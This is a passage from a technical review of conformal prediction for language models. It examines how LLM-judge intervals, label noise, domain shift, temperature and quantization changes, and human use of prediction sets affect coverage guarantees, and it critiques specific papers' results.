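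Both papers report tests of GPT-4o mini on SummEval. The interval columns in this table use R2CCP, the method that best balances width and coverage according to the interval paper. Widths are in points, and the widest possible interval, from 1 to 5, is 4 points wide.

| Criterion | Ratings in Gupta and Kumar's set | Coverage | Interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.2 of 5 | 93% | 1.97 | 90% |
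| Coherence | 4.5 of 5 | 97% | 2.62 | 90% |
| Consistency | 4.8 of 5 | 94% | 0.69 | 91% |
| Fluency | 5.0 of 5 | 99.5% | 0.92 | 89% |

The two criteria that looked least reliable in the audit have the narrowest intervals, probably mainly because Gupta and Kumar's score penalises a consistently harsh judge. In the interval experiments, GPT-4o mini's raw fluency rating differed from the mean human rating by an average of 2.0 points. The interval methods learn and correct for this offset, and the midpoint of the interval was only 0.5 points from the mean human rating.

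That correction would help a judge that decides which answers are acceptable. If an answer needs a rating of at least 4, a judge that rates two points too low rejects many good answers, and one that rates two points too high accepts many bad ones. But the correction did much less to improve the order of the summaries, raising the rank correlation with human fluency ratings from 0.22 for the raw ratings to 0.33 for the midpoints.

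A poor judge can still produce narrow intervals. Of the four criteria, fluency had one of the narrowest intervals but the weakest rank correlation. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so a narrow interval near the top of the scale would contain most of the human ratings even without a judge. A fairer measure of a judge is how much narrower its intervals are than an interval computed from human ratings alone.

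The intervals for relevance are about two points wide, so one rating leaves much uncertain. From an interval of 3 to 5, for example, a user cannot tell whether people would give the summary at least a 4.

Results on the reasoning datasets were worse. R2CCP's intervals were 1.6 to 3.0 points wide and covered only 84% to 88% of human ratings. Another method covered 95% to 97%, but its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide, which is most of the scale. The paper attributes the low coverage to the small datasets. However, the ranking argument holds for any sample size, so a small calibration set should make coverage vary between splits without lowering the average this much. More likely, some methods did not follow the split conformal procedure, for example by fitting the regression and setting the threshold on the same data.

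Moving the ends of the intervals to allowed ratings raised R2CCP's coverage on these datasets to between 87% and 92%, with almost no change in average width. An interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only one whole-number rating (3), but an interval from 2 to 4 contains three (2, 3 and 4). The number of ratings in an interval is therefore more informative than its width in points.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* uses the same datasets and judges but combines the three judges' intervals. It takes a weighted average of their endpoints, then widens or narrows the result by an amount calibrated on another 10% of the data. This adjustment should restore 90% average coverage however poor the original intervals were. But with one of the nine methods, the combined intervals covered only 71% to 79% of ratings on the reasoning datasets. The coverage and width of most combined results are also close to plain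 averages of the three single-judge results. Averaging the endpoints would explain the widths but not the coverage, so these results are weak evidence that combining judges helps.

### Random label errors

Mistakes in human labels affect calibration too. Badshah and colleagues tested this with SCOPE, a method that lets a judge decline comparisons when it is uncertain. The judge reads each pair of responses in both orders, and SCOPE averages the two probabilities the judge gives to the same response. If response A gets 0.9 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second, the average is 0.7. The uncertainty score is highest when the average is 0.5, so a judge whose preference flips with the order gets a high score.

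Calibration uses human preferences as the labels and picks the most lenient uncertainty cut-off for which

number of wrong decisions ≤ α × (number of decisions) − 1.

With α = 0.1, for example, 200 decisions may include at most 19 mistakes. On the three main benchmarks, the error rate among decisions averaged between 9.7% and 9.9%. The judges decided between 25% and 98% of comparisons, depending on the model and the benchmark. On JudgeBench, the two smallest models decided only 2% and 11%.

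The theorem behind SCOPE, which bounds the error rate among decisions at α for any judge, fails for a judge that guesses at random. Such a judge will occasionally get its ten most confident calibration decisions right by luck, which satisfies the rule, and then half of its later decisions will be wrong. The proof treats the new comparison as interchangeable with the calibration comparisons even after the calibration comparisons have been used to set the cut-off. The measured error rates suggest that the problem had little effect with 1,000 calibration comparisons and judges that did better than guessing.

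To imitate careless annotation, Badshah and colleagues flipped up to 20% of the calibration labels at random and left the test labels alone. Simple arithmetic predicts the outcome. If a share e of decisions is wrong and a share ε of labels is flipped, the apparent error rate is

e(1 − ε) + (1 − e)ε.

With ε = 5%, an apparent error rate of 10% corresponds to a true error rate of 5.6%. With ε = 10%, even perfect decisions appear wrong 10% of the time. The table compares this calculation, which ignores the small correction of −1, with the results for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench at a 10% target.

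| Labels flipped | Highest true error rate that passes | Measured error rate | Comparisons decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.8% | 98% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 82% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 15% | none | no decisions | 0% |
| 20% | none | no decisions | 0% |

The error rate stayed at or below 10% for all four judges on all three benchmarks. The method declines to answer instead of making more mistakes, which Badshah and colleagues call the desirable way to fail, and users would at least notice that something was wrong.

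### Why systematic bias is worse

Random flips are relatively harmless here. Most of the judge's decisions are right, so a flip usually makes a right decision look wrong, which tightens the cut-off. Systematic errors can loosen it.

If the calibration labels come from another model that shares half of the judge's mistakes, half of the judge's errors go undetected. A judge that is wrong on 20% of comparisons then appears to be wrong on 10%, so the method accepts every decision and the user gets twice the promised error rate. Only 10% of the labels are wrong, the same share as in the third row of the table, where random flips cut the measured error rate to 0.5%. The two cases therefore can't be told apart by overall label accuracy.

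SCOPE's reassuring result doesn't carry over to prediction sets, even when the errors are random. A candidate set has a label for every answer, rather than one label per comparison, so a single wrong acceptance can make a failed set look successful. The 0.64 probability calculated earlier came from random errors alone.

### Estimating the judge's error rates

The judge's verdicts can still be useful if its error rates are known. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate these rates from a small sample that people have also labelled. They aim to establish, with 95% confidence, that a model's failure rate is below some limit. In one simulation, they combine 100 human labels with 10,000 judge labels.

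Let t be the share of wrong responses that the judge flags as wrong, and f the share of right responses that it flags by mistake. These are the true and false positive rates, and a wrong response escapes with probability 1 − t. The judge then flags a share

f + (t − f) × (failure rate)

of all responses. If t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and the judge flags 26%, the estimated failure rate is (0.26 − 0.1)/0.8 = 20%.

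The test also has to allow for errors in the estimates of t and f. Suppose the limit is 25% and the human sample contains 20 wrong responses and 80 right ones. The table shows how low the estimated failure rate must be for the test to certify the model in several cases, based on Feng and colleagues' formula.

| Evidence | Estimated failure rate needed |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | below 17.9% |
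| With 10,000 labels from a judge with t = 0.9, f = 0.1 | below 18.7% |
| With 10,000 labels from a judge with t = 0.8, f = 0.2 | below 13.9% |
| With 10,000 labels and t = 0.9, f = 0.1 known exactly | below 24.1% |

The better judge hardly helps, and using the weaker one makes the test harder to pass than ignoring that judge would. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating t and f on only 100 responses, and more judge labels cannot reduce that part.

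Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers. Their test outperformed a test using human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but not when it was poor. A rival approach, prediction-powered inference, uses the judge's verdicts only to reduce noise in an estimate based on human labels. It usually certified good models more often. Feng and colleagues describe their guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. This error could matter when the human sample contains few wrong responses.

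This method tests individual responses, but the same idea applies to prediction sets if people check whole sets. Suppose the judge passes 90% of sets, and people check a random 200 sets that were not used in calibration. They find 6 that the judge passed although no answer was acceptable. That is 3% of the sample, and an exact binomial limit puts the true share at no more than about 6%, with 95% confidence. Adding the 10% of sets that the judge fails gives a true failure rate of at most about 16%. This approach works even if the judge's mistakes are systematic or concentrated on a few topics, because it directly measures how often the judge passes a set with no acceptable answer.

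However, those 200 prompts could calibrate the threshold without any judge verdicts. People would check each prompt's candidates from the best score downwards until they found an acceptable one. Average coverage would then be at least 90% by the usual theorem, and by Vovk's formula, coverage would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. SCOPE also needed few human labels, as Qwen2.5-32B decided 96% of RewardBench comparisons with 200 labels and 98% with 1,000. Judge-made labels are therefore most attractive when people cannot label even a few hundred prompts, but then nobody can measure the judge's errors accurately either.

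### Calibrating several judges together

A small number of human labels can also calibrate a panel of judges. The judges then only supply scores, and people's labels decide what is correct. Li argues that such a panel should keep its weak judges, because a judge with a known bias still provides information. If a judge is right with probability a, its vote gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). The weight is 0.85 for a judge that is right 70% of the time and −0.85 for one that is right 30% of the time, so the second judge's vote counts for the opposite answer. A judge that is right half the time gets zero weight. A final step with three adjustable parameters turns the weighted total into a probability.

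Li tested panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks and measured log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer). On JudgeBench, the full panel's loss was 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the five most accurate judges. On RewardBench 2, the full panel's loss was 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the top five. The method appeared to need very few labels. On JudgeBench, the full panel's loss fell from 0.567 with 20 labels to 0.018 with 30.

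These losses are suspiciously low. Every wrong decision adds at least ln 2 = 0.69 to the total, so at an average loss of 0.016, at most 2.3% of decisions can be wrong. Before the final step, the same panel was wrong on 26% of JudgeBench pairs. The final step barely changes the order of the scores, so it could remove nearly all of these errors only by moving the score cut-off for choosing between the two answers.

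One possible explanation is that the right answer almost always had the same label in the data, so the final step could learn to predict that label regardless of the judges' outputs. Temperature scaling, a simpler adjustment that cannot move the cut-off, left the loss at about 0.55, which fits this explanation. Until someone rules it out, planning on 30 labels is risky.

Li's theoretical argument, which does not depend on these experiments, is that an extra judge can never make the best possible prediction worse if the judges' behavior is known perfectly. With limited labels, however, the weights are estimates. The weighting formula also assumes that judges make mistakes independently, so if ten judges share a misconception, it counts their votes as ten separate pieces of evidence for the same wrong answer.

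In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) get several votes from a single judge by asking it, in six different wordings, whether a response meets each item on a list of criteria. Verdicts that change with the wording get less weight. Calibration uses about 2,000 labels from 200 prompts. The paper's theorem limits how often a correct verdict gets a low weight, but the danger for judge-made labels is a wrong verdict with a high weight. A verdict that stays the same across all six wordings gets the maximum weight, even if it is wrong.

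## Tests under changed conditions and studies of people using the sets

Most experiments on prediction sets split one benchmark at random, which makes the calibration and test prompts exchangeable. Real users ask about subjects missing from the calibration prompts, and providers change their models and settings. Researchers have tested some of these changes, mainly on multiple-choice questions, and coverage often fell far below its target.

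### Calibrating on one subject and answering another

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and tested it on 13 other subjects. They set the target error rate at 28%, just above the highest sampling-failure rate they estimated for any subject. The sets missed the right answer more than 28% of the time in most subjects, and 83% of the time in mathematics.

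Many of the sets were empty. Suppose a threshold chosen using psychology questions keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.6. On a mathematics question, the model may spread its probability over several options, none reaching 0.6, so the set is empty. A small set usually indicates confidence, but here it results from a threshold chosen for a different subject.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. For each of 16 open models, they calibrated on each of 17 MMLU subjects and tested on each of the others, which gives 272 combinations per model. The target coverage was 90%. Every model had coverage well below 90% on some combinations, and several models were below 90% on more than half of them.

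### Declining unfamiliar questions

SConU tries to restore coverage by refusing questions on which the model is unusually uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predictions and computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration questions at least as uncertain) / (n + 1).

If two of 99 calibration questions are at least as uncertain as the new one, p is 0.03, and the system declines to answer at a significance level of 5%. A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question only if its prediction set, calibrated on the other questions, contains the right answer.

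After screening, the error rate in mathematics fell from 83% to 15%, and the rates in other subjects were at most 28%. When SConU-Pro was calibrated on psychology or biology, every remaining question got a set with exactly one answer, and most error rates were zero. An 8-billion-parameter model could plausibly achieve this only if the screening removed a large share of the questions. As with GPS, the results mean little without the share of questions declined.

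The p-value limits how often the system declines questions that resemble the calibration set, but not how often it errs on unfamiliar questions that pass. For example, when a model confidently repeats a misconception, its entropy is low and the question passes.

Wang and colleagues also report violations within single subjects and take them as evidence against exchangeability. For Qwen-2-7B on health questions, the average error rate was 10.2% against a target of 10%. But they split the health questions at random, which makes them exchangeable. The 0.2-point difference is ordinary chance, since the error rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of almost 3 percentage points.

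### Reweighting the calibration set

Another remedy gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. Suppose a calibration set has 80 history questions and 20 law questions, but half of the users' questions are about law. Each prompt is weighted by its subject's share of the users' questions divided by that subject's share of the calibration set. A history question gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a law question gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. That total includes some weight for the new prompt, placed at a score of infinity, just as the ordinary formula adds 1 to n.

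Reweighting with the correct weights restores the coverage guarantee if only the mix of prompts has changed, so the model must be as reliable on users' law questions as on those in the calibration set. Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100²/156.25 = 64 instead of 100.

Prompts rarely come with such labels, so Lin and colleagues estimate the weights. They turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones. A calibration prompt that the classifier misclassifies as new gets a high weight. This requires a batch of prompts from the new subject but no answers to them. The weight at infinity equals the largest weight of any calibration prompt, so one very unusual prompt can't make the procedure return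 every option.

The method raised the median coverage of all 16 models and made the worst shortfalls less common, but its sets were modestly larger. It helped most where ordinary calibration had performed worst. Lin and colleagues conclude that it adapts to the change of subject instead of just enlarging every set. But enlarging every set would produce a similar pattern, because coverage of 60% has more room to rise than coverage of 98%. Comparing the method with ordinary calibration at a stricter target, chosen to give sets of the same average size, would distinguish the two explanations.

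The theorem guarantees 90% coverage minus a term that measures how much the scores differ between the old and new subjects. Nobody can calculate that term without correct answers from the new subject, and it may be large. With a couple of hundred of those answers, one can calibrate on them directly, which restores the ordinary guarantee without reweighting. Reweighting is more useful when there are many new prompts but few correct answers to them.

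### Scores from internal activations

A score that ranks answers well in every subject would keep the sets small even when the threshold has to be lenient. *Beyond Surface Statistics* looks for such a score in the model's internal activations. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, then converts the last layer's activations into token probabilities. The method applies this conversion at every layer, so each layer gives a probability for every token of a response. It does this once with the question before the response and once without the question.

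If a layer gives a token a probability of 0.4 with the question and 0.1 without it, the token contributes ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. The method averages these values over the tokens in each layer and adds the averages across layers. It then rescales the totals so that the best response to each question gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Finally, it averages the rescaled total with the answer's share of the samples.

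With calibration on one MMLU-Pro subject and testing on another, the new score from *Beyond Surface Statistics* had an average error rate of 11.9% across five models, compared with 14.4% for SConU-Pro. The average set also shrank from 2.17 answers to 1.80. A looser threshold could have reduced errors only by making the sets larger, so the score must rank answers better across subjects. On trivia questions without a change of subject, it also reduced both the error rate and the set size. On CoQA, which asks questions about a given text, it made the sets smaller but left the error rate almost unchanged. The paper claims a better score but no guarantee under changed conditions.

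The rescaling in the printed formula can make a unanimous answer look less reliable than a disputed one, unless the code treats unanimous answers differently. If all ten samples are the letter B, they have the same total, so each is rescaled to 0 and the answer's reliability is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. If six samples are B and four are C, and B has the higher total, B gets (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. A unanimous wrong answer also gets the same score as a unanimous right one, so for one-letter answers the method cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

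### The same model with different settings

Coverage can fail even when the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed two settings that providers often adjust: temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities, and quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They combined four temperatures with three levels of precision and tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

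The table shows average coverage when the deployed model ran at the lowest temperature, 0.5, with four-bit weights. The target was 90%. The last two columns come from calibrating the same model under the other 11 combinations of settings.

| Dataset | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
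| DBpedia-14 (classifying encyclopedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Much of the loss occurs because changing the temperature changes the scale of the scores, even though the model still ranks the options in the same order. Suppose a question has two options, and at temperature 1 the model gives the right one a probability of 0.2 and the wrong one 0.8. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling them to sum to one, so the right option's probability falls to 0.06 and its nonconformity score rises from 0.80 to 0.94. A threshold of 0.80, calibrated at temperature 1, then excludes it.

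On easy tasks the effect can go the other way. If the right option has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, its score is 0.20, compared with 0.06 at temperature 0.5 and 0.33 at temperature 2. A threshold calibrated at a low temperature is then too strict for a higher one. This reversal is probably part of the reason Doula and Mühlhäuser found that no simple ordering of the settings predicts the damage. On DBpedia-14, coverage under the worst calibration, averaged over all four deployment temperatures, ranged from 22% to 89% across models.

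They conclude that temperature and quantization can each cause the problem alone. Their averages do not establish this for quantization, because even when the deployed temperature is fixed, the averages include calibrations at other temperatures. Changing the deployed model's precision made little difference to those averages, which suggests that temperature caused most of the problem.

If the deployed settings are unknown, one can calibrate under every plausible combination and use the most lenient of the resulting thresholds. This restored coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. For multiple-choice questions, a user who can read the model's raw outputs can, with less work, compute the scores at one fixed temperature, whatever temperature the provider uses to generate text. This does not work with sampled answers, because temperature also changes which answers the model produces.

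A new version of a model can change the ranking of answers as well as the scale of their scores, so its effect on coverage is harder to predict. Doula and Mühlhäuser kept each model's training fixed and did not measure this effect. Lin and colleagues leave reworded prompts and outdated knowledge to future work.

### Hard questions and particular groups

Even when conditions don't change, average coverage can hide failures on hard questions or in particular groups. Without further assumptions, no useful procedure can guarantee coverage for every prompt, so a natural compromise would be to guarantee it for every group above a certain size. A crude way to guarantee 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of prompts is to require 99% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 10% of it.

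*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* proves that no method can do essentially better than this if the guarantee has to hold for every possible group of that size and every distribution. Such a guarantee is often impossible for sampled text, because the model would have to sample an acceptable answer for at least 99% of prompts. The practical alternative is to calibrate separately for a few groups chosen in advance, such as subjects or languages.

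Several experiments have measured how error rates vary with set size, which a user can see. For Vicuna-7B on clinical questions, with a target error rate of 30%, Wang and colleagues found error rates of 32% for sets with one option, 38% for sets with two and 21% for sets with three. Screening changed these to 32%, 30% and 7%, so it helped least for one-option sets, where the model looked most certain. In the cross-subject tests in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, the new score had an average error rate of 11.9%, but the rate was 19.4% in the worst set-size group.

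Coverage can also fail for groups defined by the right answer. If melanoma makes up 5% of the skin conditions in a clinic, a procedure can miss every melanoma and still have 95% coverage. For classifiers, Campos and colleagues describe calibrating a separate threshold for each label on the examples that have that label. Coverage then holds for melanoma patients as a group. Free text has no fixed list of labels, so this solution can't be applied to it directly.

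### What a person can infer from a set

A doctor who knows that a patient has a 10% chance of melanoma can weigh that chance against the cost of a test, but a prediction set does not give this probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* examines how a rational person could use a set to make a decision, and finds that the set alone does not determine which option to choose.

Suppose a doctor looks at a photograph and thinks that eczema has a probability of 60%, psoriasis 30% and melanoma 10%. A model with 90% coverage returns the set {psoriasis, melanoma}. Three of the strategies in the paper lead to different conclusions:

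- Give the set a total probability of 90% and divide it in proportion to the earlier beliefs. Psoriasis gets 67.5%, melanoma 22.5% and eczema 10%.
- Treat every member as equally likely and ignore everything else, which gives psoriasis and melanoma 50% each.
- Guard against the worst case in the set and refer the patient urgently, whatever the probabilities.

The first strategy rests on a misreading of the guarantee, because 90% is an average over all patients, and sets of this kind may contain the correct diagnosis much more or less often. The second also discards what the doctor knew. The third can be sensible when a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary referral, but it would send many healthy people to a specialist if the sets were large.

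A doctor's best strategy would use records of how often each diagnosis was right when the model returned exactly the same set. With ten possible diagnoses there are 1,023 non-empty sets, so few clinics would have enough records. The doctor may also know things the model doesn't, such as the patient's history, and the set doesn't show how to combine that knowledge with the model's output.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* cites participants who formed their own opinion before checking whether the set included it, and others who considered only the labels in the set. In interviews, clinicians said they would use sets to rule dangerous conditions in or out. Ruling out is riskier, because a procedure can achieve marginal coverage and still miss a rare condition every time.

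### Experiments with people

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that sets help people. In a preregistered trial, 450 paid participants each did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. One group had no help, another saw the model's top three labels, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set, so the only difference was that the conformal sets varied in size and were smaller on average.

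In all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three labels. In the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. The differences were statistically significant and of medium size. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

The trial had no group that saw only the model's best answer, so it cannot show that a set is better than a single suggestion. The model alone was right on 67.2% of the emotion comments, well above the accuracy of people given sets, and it was also more accurate than they were on names. People with sets outperformed the model only on photographs. Participants never saw which label the model ranked highest, so they could not simply adopt it.

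People chose a label from the conformal set about as often as the stated coverage, for example 92% of the time when coverage was 92%. They may have learned how far to trust the sets from feedback, since they saw the correct answer after every response. Chatbot users rarely get that feedback.

Much of the benefit seems to come from smaller sets. When Cresswell and colleagues enlarged the emotion sets from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77 with the same model, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People were most accurate when the set had one label. However, for objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with its help tended to do worse than people without it.

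Later work has also studied labels. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) reuses an experiment in which people classified noisy photographs with the help of sets of 1 to 16 labels. No published study appears to have given people calibrated sets of generated text and measured their decisions.

Two studies come closer, although neither used conformal sets. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), participants saw ten responses to the same prompt. Some took agreement among the responses as a sign of accuracy, but responses can also agree because the model repeats a misconception. One participant thought that differing responses showed how much the model knew, whereas a large prediction set should convey uncertainty.

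In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two best answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. The people were right 38.3% of the time and the model alone 37.7%, a difference of less than one question.

Generated text also takes longer to read than labels, and much of it may be repetition. Wang and colleagues found that sets for trivia questions from Qwen2.5-14B averaged 9.2 responses but only 1.03 different meanings. Showing one response per semantic cluster would spare people most of the reading, but if a cluster mixes right and wrong answers, the right one could be left out.

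### The range of tests and the running costs

The experiments under changed conditions used open models, mostly small ones, which are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Answers were usually a single letter or label. For open-ended questions, *Beyond Surface Statistics* limited responses to 36 tokens. Researchers have tested sets of longer texts, such as X-ray reports and news summaries, but only on random splits of one dataset. Few experiments have tested longer chains of reasoning, and their results were poor.

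Running costs depend mainly on the score:

| Score | Responses per question | Other computation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of listed options | None | One pass through the model | Token probabilities |
| Likelihood of sampled answers | Usually up to 20 or 25 | Very little | Token probabilities |
| Agreement among samples | 10 to 50 | Grouping by meaning | Text only |
| Internal activations | 10 to 50 | A second pass over each response | The model's activations |
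| Ratings from a judge model | One for each candidate | At least one judgement per response | Text only |

Calibration adds work at the start. With 1,000 prompts and 20 responses each, the model has to write 20,000 responses, and a judge that rates them all has to make as many judgements. The amount of human work varies more. Benchmarks come with reference answers, but an organisation with its own prompts has to write reference answers or have people check responses. At SCOPE-Gen's average of 4.2 checks per X-ray prompt, a radiologist would make about 2,500 checks for 600 prompts.

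The organisation has to repeat some of this work whenever the model or its settings change. It can reuse its reference answers, but it needs new responses to every calibration prompt. If people judged the old responses directly, they have to judge the new ones too.

None of these works reports coverage from a system in everyday use, though there is some commercial interest. Zhexiao Lin did most of the work on reweighting during an internship at the insurer Munich Re, and Cresswell and colleagues work at Layer 6 AI and TD Securities. In a deployed system, users' questions would arrive without correct answers, unlike benchmark questions, so coverage could fall from 90% to 60% without anyone noticing unless the operator regularly had people check a sample of recent prediction sets.
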